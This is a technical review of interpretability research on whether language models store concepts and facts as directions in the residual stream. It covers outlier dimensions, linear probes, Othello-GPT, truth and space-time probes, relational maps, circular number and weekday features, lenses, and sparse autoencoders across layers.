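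Other coordinates are large at nearly every token. Researchers usually call these outlier dimensions, and their main function may be to set the scale of the other coordinates. Apart from a factor of √d, normalization divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the third coordinate is 12 instead, the length is 13 and the result is about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two coordinates are now less than half what they were without the large third one.

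Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found coordinates like this in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model they trained, coordinate 304 was consistently large. After dividing the vector by its length, the model multiplied this coordinate by as little as 0.004 and most others by about 1. Coordinate 304 therefore affects the scale of the whole vector but nearly vanishes before the vector reaches the next sublayer.

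This scaling is useful to the model. When Qiu and colleagues capped the stream's values at 100 in a 2-billion-parameter model, training failed. When they instead added a small gate that could rescale the normalized vector directly, the largest value fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly. They still used Adam, so Adam alone doesn't explain the outliers' size. A plausible reading of both lines of evidence is that normalization makes large values useful, while Adam aligns them with coordinates.

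Outlier dimensions in the last layer have a different function. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models and found that these dimensions usually push the prediction towards common words. Pythia-12B has 36 of them among its 5,120 coordinates. Zeroing those 36 reduced the model's next-token accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent, whereas zeroing 36 random coordinates had almost no effect. When the researchers kept only the 36, accuracy was 4.7 percent and the model predicted "the" for about 15,000 of 50,000 texts. But removing the outlier dimensions hardly affected OPT-13B or Gemma-9B.

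Knowing which words are common is a kind of knowledge, and it's the closest any of these coordinates comes to storing something about the world. But it is a default that applies to almost every prompt, and in Pythia-12B it is spread across dozens of coordinates.

### Reading a task from one coordinate

The strongest evidence that a single coordinate can hold knowledge comes from *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* by Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023). They fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. For each model, they took the coordinate that varied most between sentences and classified each sentence using only whether that coordinate was above or below a threshold.

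In GPT-2, using a single coordinate worked almost as well as using the full vector, averaging 79.66 percent accuracy compared with 81.90. On film reviews the gap was less than a tenth of a percentage point. One coordinate also matched the full Pythia-410M model at judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The method did much worse on BERT, where average accuracy fell from 83.58 to 69.43 percent, and on RoBERTa, where it fell from 88.17 to 71.21.

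These results show that outlier dimensions are not always noise, but they are much weaker evidence that a coordinate stores a concept. Fine-tuning trains the model to separate two classes, and it may do so by moving their vectors apart along a direction that involves many coordinates. Any coordinate with a large enough share of that direction would then separate the classes too. Consistent with this explanation, Rudman and colleagues found that many coordinates could each be used alone to perform the task, and that those with higher variance generally worked better. In BERT, the coordinate with the fifth-largest variance came within 0.56 percent of the full model's performance on the question-answering task, but the one with the largest variance did badly.

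A two-way label is also far simpler than a fact, because one threshold can separate good reviews from bad ones but can't pick out Paris from thousands of cities. Rudman and colleagues read the label from the coordinate without testing whether changing that coordinate alone changes the model's answer. They caution against generalizing from one model to others, and note that they tested only small models on two-way tasks.

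Macocco and colleagues' results suggest that before fine-tuning, the last layer's outlier dimensions do something much more general. None of this work shows a single coordinate holding a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Ordinary concepts could still partly align with coordinates, since most of these studies looked only at the extreme ones. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with outlier coordinates, but they report no measurements.

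### Which claims survive a change of coordinates

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize the rotation argument in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They ask researchers to name the object they are studying, the procedure that finds it, the property they claim it has, and the group of transformations they regard as mere changes of description. A group is a set of transformations that we can combine and undo, such as all rotations of a space. If a transformation leaves the model's outputs unchanged but alters the property, then the property belongs to a particular set of weights and not to the function the model computes.

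If the 447th coordinate measures whether something is in Paris, rotating the model makes that false, but some direction still measures it, because the direction rotates with everything else. Rotation and uniform rescaling preserve the angles between directions, but stretching the space along one axis generally changes them.

Stretching a coordinate also separates two kinds of direction that are easy to confuse, those used to read the stream and those added to it. Suppose a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, reads the stream with the weights (1, 1), and a researcher steers the model by adding (1, 1). If we double the first coordinate of every stream vector, the steering vector becomes (2, 1), but the probe has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The two vectors now point in different directions, whereas a rotation would have kept them identical. Comparing a probe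 with a steering vector by their angle therefore assumes a particular geometry, which Yao and colleagues say researchers often leave unstated.

The normalization steps inside a transformer support the assumption that lengths and angles in the residual stream are meaningful, because these steps measure length in the usual way. Stretching the stream along one axis would change those lengths and usually the outputs as well. Inside an attention head, however, we can stretch the keys and compensate in the queries without changing any attention score or the residual stream, so angles between keys reveal little about what the model computes.

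A special direction doesn't have to be a coordinate, either. In a 2026 forum post that has not been peer reviewed, Guda used the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict as a reference direction. If the stream's coordinates are rotated, this vector rotates with them, so measurements relative to it don't depend on the choice of coordinates. In the models Guda tested, it was nearly perpendicular, at 84 to 87 degrees, to the directions in which the stream varied most between prompts.

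Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose coordinates are real features of that model. They still require evidence that a pattern recurs across training runs for any broader claim. For example, massive activations occur in several model families, but their coordinates differ between models. They are at 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B, and at 2100 and 4743 in Llama 2 13B.

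## Reading concepts from directions with probes

Most of the evidence that models represent concepts as directions comes from probes. Researchers train a probe to predict something about the text, such as the city a landmark stands in, from a residual stream vector.

### Finding a direction

To look for "located in Paris", we could run a model on the names of many landmarks, record the vector at the last token of each name after a chosen layer, and label each vector with the right city. A linear probe gives each vector h a score

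w · h + b

and training sets the weights w and the number b so that the scores fit the labels. For a yes-or-no concept, researchers usually use logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability. For a quantity such as latitude, they often use ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights. If the rows of A are the recorded vectors, Y holds the right answers and λ sets the size of the penalty, the best weights (with the data centred) are

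W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

A simpler method is the difference of means, in which we average the vectors of each class and subtract one average from the other.

The two methods can give different directions, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose a stream with two coordinates represents both a landmark's city and its fame. The model writes (1, 0) for a landmark in Paris and (−1, 0) for one in Rome, then adds (1, 1) multiplied by the landmark's fame, which can be −2, 0 or 2. The six possible vectors are:

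- Paris: (−1, −2), (1, 0), (3, 2)
- Rome: (−3, −2), (−1, 0), (1, 2)

The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction the model uses for the city. As a classifier, it gets two of the six landmarks wrong, because it uses only the sign of the first coordinate, which is negative for the obscure Paris landmark and positive for the famous Roman one. The weights (1, −1) get all six right, because the first coordinate minus the second is 1 for every Paris landmark and −1 for every Roman one. Logistic regression arrives at these weights because they cancel out the effect of fame.

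The direction that classifies the city better, (1, −1), is worse for changing it. Adding (2, 0) to a Roman landmark's vector changes only the city. Adding (1, −1) raises the probe's score by the same amount but also lowers the landmark's fame by one, because (1, −1) equals (2, 0) minus one unit of fame, (1, 1).

For classification, Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions along which vectors vary within a class. They prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if data is unlimited and both classes vary in the same way.

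### What a successful probe shows

A linear probe that works on new examples shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. Later layers might not read that direction, or the probe might combine several simpler features that the model uses separately.

A probe's accuracy can also come partly from what the probe itself learns in training. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, note that probes can overestimate what a network contains for this reason, and that a control task helps. In a control task, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, the researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned the random labels, so any success must come from the probe memorizing them. If a probe is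 95 percent accurate on the real labels and 90 percent on the random ones, its accuracy is little evidence about the model. If it is only 55 percent accurate on the random ones, the model probably supplies most of the answer.

In the landmark example, a probe tested on new sentences about the same landmarks could succeed by memorizing the landmarks. Testing it on landmarks it has never seen prevents this. A second check is to run the probe on an untrained network, which shows how much it can extract from the architecture and the input alone.

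### The Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from its activations, but linear probes did badly, so the result looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

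Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, re-examined the same model, which has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 coordinates. Linear probes trained to label each square as black, white or empty were 62 to 75 percent accurate, depending on the layer. When they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, accuracy rose to 90.9 percent at the earliest point they tested and reached 99.6 percent in later layers. Always guessing the most common state of each square gave 61.8 percent accuracy, and probes on an untrained network reached about 35 percent.

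The first labels failed because the colours swap roles after every move. If the first coordinate is 1 for a piece that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and the second is 1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones, then black pieces are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white pieces are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two colours, although the first coordinate alone separates mine from yours.

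A failed linear probe may therefore only mean that the researcher chose the wrong concept. This makes the strong form of the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can always look for better labels. Nanda and colleagues recognize this problem. They ask whether a neuron that tracks the square of a distance represents distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly, and suggest that the answer may depend on the observer.

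They also tested whether the model uses its board representation by adding the probe directions to the stream to flip a piece. The predicted moves changed to fit the new board, with an average of 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without the intervention. This test was necessary because a probe can find a representation that the model does not use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer Othello model that plays legal moves about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe reads the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger models, but the model's choice of moves does not depend on that representation. A four-layer model does use its board representation.

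Even the eight-layer model seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves at an earlier layer than they could read the whole board. Changing the board representation still changed the model's moves in these positions, so the model may use the board to refine moves it has already begun to compute.

Knowing the direction also helped researchers find the layer that writes it. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares players have already used, and the vectors they write point almost opposite to the "empty" directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. A probe for empty squares was 76.8 percent accurate before these heads wrote to the residual stream and 98.9 percent afterwards.

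### Truth

Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, and what Spanish words mean. They swapped activations between prompts and found that information about the whole statement collects at its final punctuation mark, and they took their activation vectors from that position.

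Probes for a truth direction can easily pick up something else, such as how probable the text is. Llama 2 70B, for example, usually assigns a higher probability to true statements about cities than to false ones. Negated statements help separate truth from probability. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but contains a familiar pairing, and across negated statements about cities, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63. Probes trained to recognize probable text did worse than chance on datasets where the two were negatively correlated, so the models must represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

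The truth probes often transferred to new subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95 percent accurate on the Spanish translations. But at one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the one for the same statements with "not" added.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and close association, such as that between Beijing and China. Call these two directions t and a, and suppose they are perpendicular and equally strong. In ordinary statements, truth and association go together, so the difference of means is along t + a. Negation reverses the association, which gives t − a. The product of the two is

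(t + a) · (t − a) = |t|² − |a|² = 0

so they are perpendicular even though both contain the same truth direction. Adding them cancels a and leaves 2t. This would explain why probes trained on both kinds of statement generalized better.

The direction that classified best was again not the best for changing the model's output. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the difference-of-means direction computed from both kinds of city statement moved the model 85 percent of the way towards treating false translations as true. The logistic regression direction moved it 33 percent of the way, although the two probes classified translations about equally well.

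The statements were all simple and uncontroversial, so a direction that tracks whether a statement is commonly believed would have given similar results. A truth direction also may separate the true statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris from the false one that it is in Rome, but it doesn't encode which city the tower is in, so the model must represent particular facts like this one elsewhere.

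### Place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, came closer to reading facts. They ran the names of places, people, artworks and news events through Llama 2 and used ridge regression to predict the latitude and longitude of each place and a date for each of the others. They tested the probes on names not used in training and measured success by R², the share of the variation in the right answers that the predictions explain. They also trained small neural networks with 256 neurons to see whether nonlinear probes did better. The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B, 60 percent of the way through its layers.

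| Dataset | Names | Linear probe, R² | Nonlinear probe, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

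The nonlinear probes performed barely better than linear ones, which suggests that the information is available in linear form. Asking the model for the location before giving the name also made little difference, so the vector at "Tower" apparently contains the location whether or not the prompt asks for it.

A probe could still produce these results if the model had no map, only a separate feature for each country. The probe could multiply the French feature by France's latitude, the Italian one by Italy's, and so on. It would then place every landmark at the centre of its country and do well overall.

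Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving entire countries out of the probe's training data. For each place they tested, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. A perfect score is zero, and random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had never seen the country. The probes tended to put unseen countries in the right direction relative to other places but in the wrong absolute position. This is some but not strong evidence for a map, since the model could have features for regions that cross national borders. When they left out whole boroughs of New York, the error was 0.433, close to random guessing.

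To find out whether the models use this information, they looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. In Llama 2 7B, setting one such neuron in layer 19 to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They showed that a probe can read the map as a whole, but not that the models use it.

### Facts as linear maps

Latitude and release date are properties that one probe can measure for every subject. A relation such as "plays the instrument" is more complicated, because a model has to turn Miles Davis into "trumpet" and Carol Jantsch into "tuba". Hernandez and colleagues asked whether one affine map could do this for every subject of a relation. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector:

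R(s) = Ws + b

Here s is the residual stream vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and R(s) should approximate the vector at the end of the model from which the answer is read.

They calculated the map from the model itself instead of training a probe. For eight example facts, they measured how small changes to the subject vector changed the final vector, and averaged the results to get W. They averaged b over the same eight facts. Because W underestimated the size of the changes, they multiplied it by a constant. They then checked how often the map and the full model gave the same answer for new subjects.

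Hernandez and colleagues tested linear maps on 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, mainly in GPT-J. They counted only facts the model answered correctly, which left 4,652 of 9,696 examples for the 26 factual relations. In 48 percent of the relations, the map matched the model for most subjects. But for the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method matched GPT-J more than 6 percent of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named the heads of 69 companies. The method generally did worst when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

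The measure of success has two weaknesses. It checks only the first token of the answer, so, as *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) points out, it can't distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights". A map can also score well by always predicting a common answer, such as "basketball" when most athletes in the dataset play it. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) compared affine maps with this strategy in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The maps scored 33 to 37 percentage points higher, so the result extends to other model families, and common answers don't fully explain it.

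Training data may explain some of the differences between relations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) found that a relation is more likely to be linear if its subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. The pattern held throughout training. According to Lee and colleagues, relations such as country and capital, whose subjects and objects often appear together, had linear maps in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, whereas company and chief executive did not. This is a correlation, and frequency may not be the only cause. But if it holds generally, results for famous facts like the Eiffel Tower's location may not apply to obscure ones.

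An affine map also contains far more numbers than a direction. A direction in GPT-J's stream has 4,096 numbers, while W has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million. The nearest equivalent to a single direction is to add the same vector to every subject, using b without W. Hernandez and colleagues tried this, and it matched the model much less often, which suggests that adding one vector is not enough to turn landmarks into the cities they are located in.

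The map is still compatible with a direction for each answer. If we ignore the final normalization, the model's score for "Paris" is the final vector multiplied by the unembedding vector w(Paris). Replacing the final vector with Ws + b gives

w(Paris) · (Ws + b) = (Wᵀw(Paris)) · s + w(Paris) · b

The last term is the same for every subject, so the evidence for Paris is, up to a scale factor, the projection of s onto the direction Wᵀw(Paris). "Located in Rome" has a different direction. For relations with a good map, we can still say that each property has a direction, but the relation itself is a matrix that produces a direction for each possible answer.

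This matrix also approximates the combined effect of all the attention and MLP sublayers between the subject vector and the output, so a good linear fit does not show which of them read the fact. The method still depends on earlier layers to write the relevant properties into the stream. It worked much less well when Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the subject's embedding, which no layer had yet added to.

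The maps can also reveal facts that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J misleading prompts, such as one that stated twice that England's capital is Oslo before asking for the capital. On prompts of this kind, the model's top answer was right only 2 percent of the time, but the map applied to the subject's vector ranked the right answer first in 54 percent of cases. The correct information was often still in the stream even though other parts of the prompt determined the output.

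### Weekdays, numbers and counts

Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for multidimensional representations that cannot be split into independent one-dimensional ones. They found that the representations of days of the week and months of the year form circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for problems such as finding the day two days after Monday.

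A circle suits the days of the week because Sunday is next to Monday, while on a line they would be at opposite ends. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is a seventh of a turn further round. The projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, about 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other days. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 would identify Monday perfectly, so a successful probe doesn't rule out a circle.

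If we intervene by adding Monday's vector to Thursday's, we get (0.10, 0.43), which points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. No single vector moves every day forward by one. Going from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78), but going from Thursday to Friday means adding (0, −0.87). Moving forward a day is a rotation, which requires a matrix, as relations between subjects and objects do.

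Numbers seem to combine a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers as generalized helices. With one circle, the number n has the coordinates

(n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

where T is how far one has to count to complete a turn. The models add two numbers by combining their angles. For example, if T is 100, then 30 is at 108 degrees and 45 is at 162, and the sum of 270 degrees corresponds to 75. This also explains why the models don't rely only on the line. In preliminary tests, GPT-J would have been much less accurate if it had added numbers along the linear part, because that part is noisy.

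Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a related structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it reproduces text with a fixed line width. To predict line breaks, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens of different lengths. It represents this count on a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate how much space is left on the line. Finally, the model arranges its estimates at right angles, so a linear boundary can separate the cases where the next word fits from those where it doesn't.

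### Small subspaces

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these curves still lie in small linear subspaces. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but the weekday circle needs only two, and a helix with one line and k circles needs 2k + 1. The coordinates within the subspace are projections, so a linear probe can read them. Engels and colleagues themselves extend the idea of superposition to allow features with several dimensions.

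This reply is meaningful only if the subspace has far fewer dimensions than an arbitrary set of as many points could need. Any seven points fit in six dimensions or fewer, so finding the weekdays in a six-dimensional subspace would be uninformative. Finding them in two dimensions is informative, as is finding the twelve months in two. The character counts also meet this condition, since they take far more values than their curve has dimensions.

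But accepting this reply means dropping part of the original claim, that adding more of a concept's direction strengthens the concept. On a circle, adding more of Monday's vector to Monday only moves the point off the circle. A subspace also contains points that may not correspond to anything, such as the centre of the circle, and we can't tell from the subspace alone which points the model uses or what the points between them mean.

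Researchers still disagree about the shapes. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circular account of weekdays, using 6,720 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B that express varying uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". If the model puts each day on a separate spoke, the subspace could stay the same, but the explanation of how the model uses it would change. For character counts, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning towards an idealized helix gave an average line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, slightly better than the 7.9 from fine-tuning with a count probe but much worse than the 4.6 from ordinary fine-tuning on the task.

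Layers can pass information by adding vectors to a shared stream even when a concept occupies a small subspace instead of a single direction. If the days of the week are points in a subspace, a layer can write Monday by adding the vector for its point, as long as the subspace is empty. Changing Thursday to Monday is harder because the vector to add depends on the day already there. An intervention therefore has to replace the whole component in the subspace, and a fair comparison between layers needs the right subspace for each layer.

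## Whether a direction stays the same from layer to layer

If "located in Paris" has the same direction at every layer, a single readout should detect it throughout the model. We can test this with the unembedding matrix, a readout the model already contains.

### Reading middle layers with the final readout

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to a residual stream vector from the middle of the model, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. If w(Paris) is the unembedding vector for "Paris", its score after layer l is

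w(Paris) · norm(h(l))

where norm is the final normalization. The method assumes that the middle layers already use the same directions as the last one. In late layers it usually gives sensible words, but in early layers it often gives meaningless fragments.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) designed the tuned lens to fix this. It adds a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l) for each layer, which gives the score

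w(Paris) · norm(A(l)h(l) + b(l))

Training adjusts A(l) and b(l), but not the model, so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones. Belrose and colleagues attributed the need for separate maps to representational drift, meaning that the model may rotate, stretch or shift its representations from layer to layer. One layer's map worked almost as well at nearby layers but worse at more distant ones, which suggests that the drift is gradual.

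A tuned lens can also improve on the logit lens for reasons other than rotation, such as the vector b(l), which is the same for every prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the two lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the first third of the model, the two lenses gave nearly identical readings without b(l), so the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect. The tuned lens was better there only because it had learned which words are likely in general.

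The training target is another reason that the tuned lens's need for a separate map at each layer is weaker evidence of drift than it first seems. The lens is trained to match the final output, so it can learn to predict the answer before the model has computed it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used a prompt with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model, while their own lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

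### Tracing a word's direction back through the layers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, which measures how the rest of the model responds to small changes in the stream. Adding a small vector δ after layer l changes the final vector by approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix of derivatives. They averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later tokens. Like the matrix W that Hernandez and colleagues computed for a relation, J gives a direction for each word. Ignoring the final normalization, Jᵀw(Paris) is the direction after layer l that most increases the model's tendency to output "Paris", now or later in the text. If the outputs of the remaining layers did not depend on the stream, J would be the identity matrix and this direction would equal w(Paris) at every depth. The angle between the two directions therefore measures drift.

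In Sonnet 4.5, a word's direction in the first third of the model was nearly perpendicular to its direction at the end, averaged over the vocabulary. The cosine between the two rose from near zero to about 0.7 between 38 and 58 percent of the way through the model, and approached one in the last few layers. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so a word's direction halfway through the model is clearly different from its direction at the end.

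However, the old direction may still work. Suppose the final readout uses only the first coordinate of a two-coordinate stream, and a late layer adds the second coordinate to the first. Then

J = [1 1; 0 1], w = (1, 0), Jᵀw = (1, 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows of J. The cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.71, yet adding (1, 0) before the late layer raises the final score by one, exactly as it does afterwards. The readout direction has changed only because a second direction now also contributes to the answer. A vector written along the first direction arrives unchanged.

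We therefore need interventions to find out how much the drift matters. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried replacing one intermediate concept with another, for instance by swapping the stream's components along two words' directions. In three Claude models, the answer changed to match the new concept substantially more often with each layer's Jacobian lens directions than with the fixed unembedding directions. On questions that need an unstated intermediate step, deleting the Jacobian direction also changed the output probabilities about twice as much as deleting the unembedding direction. The fixed directions still had some effect in the middle of the model.

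### The range of layers where words can be read

The Jacobian lens gives coherent readings only from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers. In earlier layers its readings are mostly noise, and in later layers they turn into predictions of the next token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call the middle range a workspace, because the model can report the concepts there and use them in many kinds of reasoning.

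One study measured how similar each word's direction was to every other word's at one layer, then checked whether another layer had the same pattern of similarities. The layers fell into an early block, a long middle block and a short late one, although the boundaries were more gradual in some models.

This comparison shows that words keep similar relations to one another through the middle layers, but it cannot show that any one direction stays fixed. A layer could rotate all the words' directions together without changing those relations, and a readout fitted before the rotation could fail after it. The same caution may apply to Sofroniew and colleagues' study of 171 emotion concepts in Sonnet 4.5, which reported stable geometry from the early-middle to the late layers.

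The start of the range might also be an artefact. The average of the derivatives could be a poor guide to early layers because so many nonlinear steps come after them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ran a test that didn't depend on the lens. In sentences such as one about a sister who has always wanted to visit a country, they replaced the embedding of the country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They measured where the resulting vector lay on the line between the vectors for the two unmixed countries at the same layer.

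In the early layers, the vector's position roughly matched the mixture, so an embedding that was 30 percent one country produced a vector about 30 percent of the way along the line. From 38 percent of the way through the model, the vector was usually close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. A small push towards one country before this point can therefore disappear, or become a complete change if it moves the vector past the threshold. So adding the same amount of a concept can have different effects at different depths, even where the concept's direction is stable.

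The lens can also read only a small part of the stream. Combinations of a few Jacobian directions accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also computed vectors for many concepts by taking the model's activations when it was asked to talk about a concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6 to 7 percent of such a vector's squared length lay in the part made of Jacobian directions. But when they swapped one concept for another by changing only that part, the new concept was among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. A change of the same size to the rest of the vector had that effect in only 5 percent.

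Most of a concept's measured direction may thus have little to do with the model's output about that concept. Two layers could have very different average vectors for a concept but share the part that determines the answer, or have similar average vectors but differ in that part.

### Tracking features with sparse autoencoders

The lenses can only find concepts that have a word in the vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of concepts in advance. They approximate each stream vector as

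h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where the vectors dᵢ are the autoencoder's dictionary of directions. Training learns the dictionary along with a rule for computing the strengths fᵢ, and penalizes or limits the number of nonzero strengths. A dictionary entry and its strength together are called a feature. Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so feature 300 at layer 5 has no particular connection to feature 300 at layer 6.

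Lawson and colleagues (2024) instead trained one autoencoder on the stream vectors from every layer, mainly in Pythia models. Since all layers share one dictionary, a feature has the same direction at every layer. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. The variance in the layer where a feature was active was about a hundred times greater across tokens than for a single token. Lawson and colleagues had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, as it would if later layers didn't change what earlier layers had written.

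These findings partly support both sides. The same direction can be useful at several depths, so it doesn't belong to one layer, but the content written along it often doesn't persist through later layers. In larger models, more features were active at several layers at once. Applying the tuned lens first to correct for drift made little difference. But the lens would not have removed much rotation if its matrices do as little in Pythia as in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5.

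Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, allow for drift in a different way. Each feature has a single strength for all layers but a separate direction at each one:

h(l) ≈ b(l) + f₁d₁(l) + … + fₙdₙ(l)

The length of dᵢ(l) shows how strongly the feature is present at layer l, and the angle between dᵢ(5) and dᵢ(20) shows how far its direction turns between layers 5 and 20. In an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually, and many remained substantial across most of the model. The crosscoder therefore finds more persistence than the shared dictionary, partly because it counts a feature as the same one even if its direction changes. If a crosscoder feature lasts for ten layers, that is evidence that the information persists, but only the angles can show whether the direction does too.

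Laptev and colleagues (2025) kept the separate autoencoders and matched their features by cosine similarity. In Gemma 2 2B, they linked features in one layer's stream to the most similar ones in the previous layer's stream and in the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers. A close match in the previous layer's stream suggests the feature was already there, while a close match only in the MLP's output suggests the MLP added it.

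A direction can change little from one layer to the next and still change a lot over many layers. Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.95 with its match one layer later, and each layer turns it in a way unrelated to the earlier turns. After 20 layers, its cosine with the original direction would be about 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. If every layer instead turned it the same way, by about 18 degrees, it would be perpendicular to the original after five layers. Close matches between neighbouring layers therefore don't show that a readout from layer 5 would work at layer 25.

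We may also learn little about facts from counting persistent features. In Sonnet 4.5, only a small fraction of autoencoder features aligned with the Jacobian directions, and the others mostly tracked syntax and low-level bookkeeping. The number of layers a typical feature lasts may therefore depend mainly on how long the model needs information about things like punctuation.

### How concept directions form and change

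*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) tracks seven concepts, including negation, causation and credibility, through the layers of 35 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, an AI model wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts. To measure how clearly each layer separates the two groups of texts, Henry divided the length of the difference between their means by the spread within the groups.

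This separation often rose and fell more than once across the layers. In OPT-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the separation for causation peaked at layers 1, 4 and 23. A concept allocation zone is the stretch of layers around one such peak, and each concept had an average of 2.2 zones per model.

In the 34 cases Henry measured, a concept's direction at a shallow peak was related to its direction at a deep peak but far from the same. The average cosine between the two was between 0.12 and 0.41 for each concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions in these models. If the direction had only become stronger or weaker, the cosine would have been close to 1. A readout fitted at the shallow peak would therefore respond only weakly to the concept's direction at the deep peak.

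These figures are consistent with either a gradual drift or two distinct ways of representing the concept. A steady drift with a cosine of 0.95 between neighbouring layers would produce an average in this range over about 20 layers. The first version of the paper described an abrupt transition between two kinds of encoding, but the second withdrew that claim after a further check found no reliable link between zone boundaries and the places where directions turned. Henry also measured only cases with more than one peak (just four models for credibility), so the cosines may exaggerate how much a typical concept drifts.

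How much the layer matters seems to depend on the model. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, a concept's direction persisted through the layers after its zone, and deleting it had a similar effect at any of those layers. The choice of layer made more difference in Qwen and Gemma models. These models are newer, so Henry can't say whether the difference comes from how they encode concepts or from something else that changed between generations. Much of the research on facts used the older models, so it may make layers look more interchangeable than they are in newer ones.

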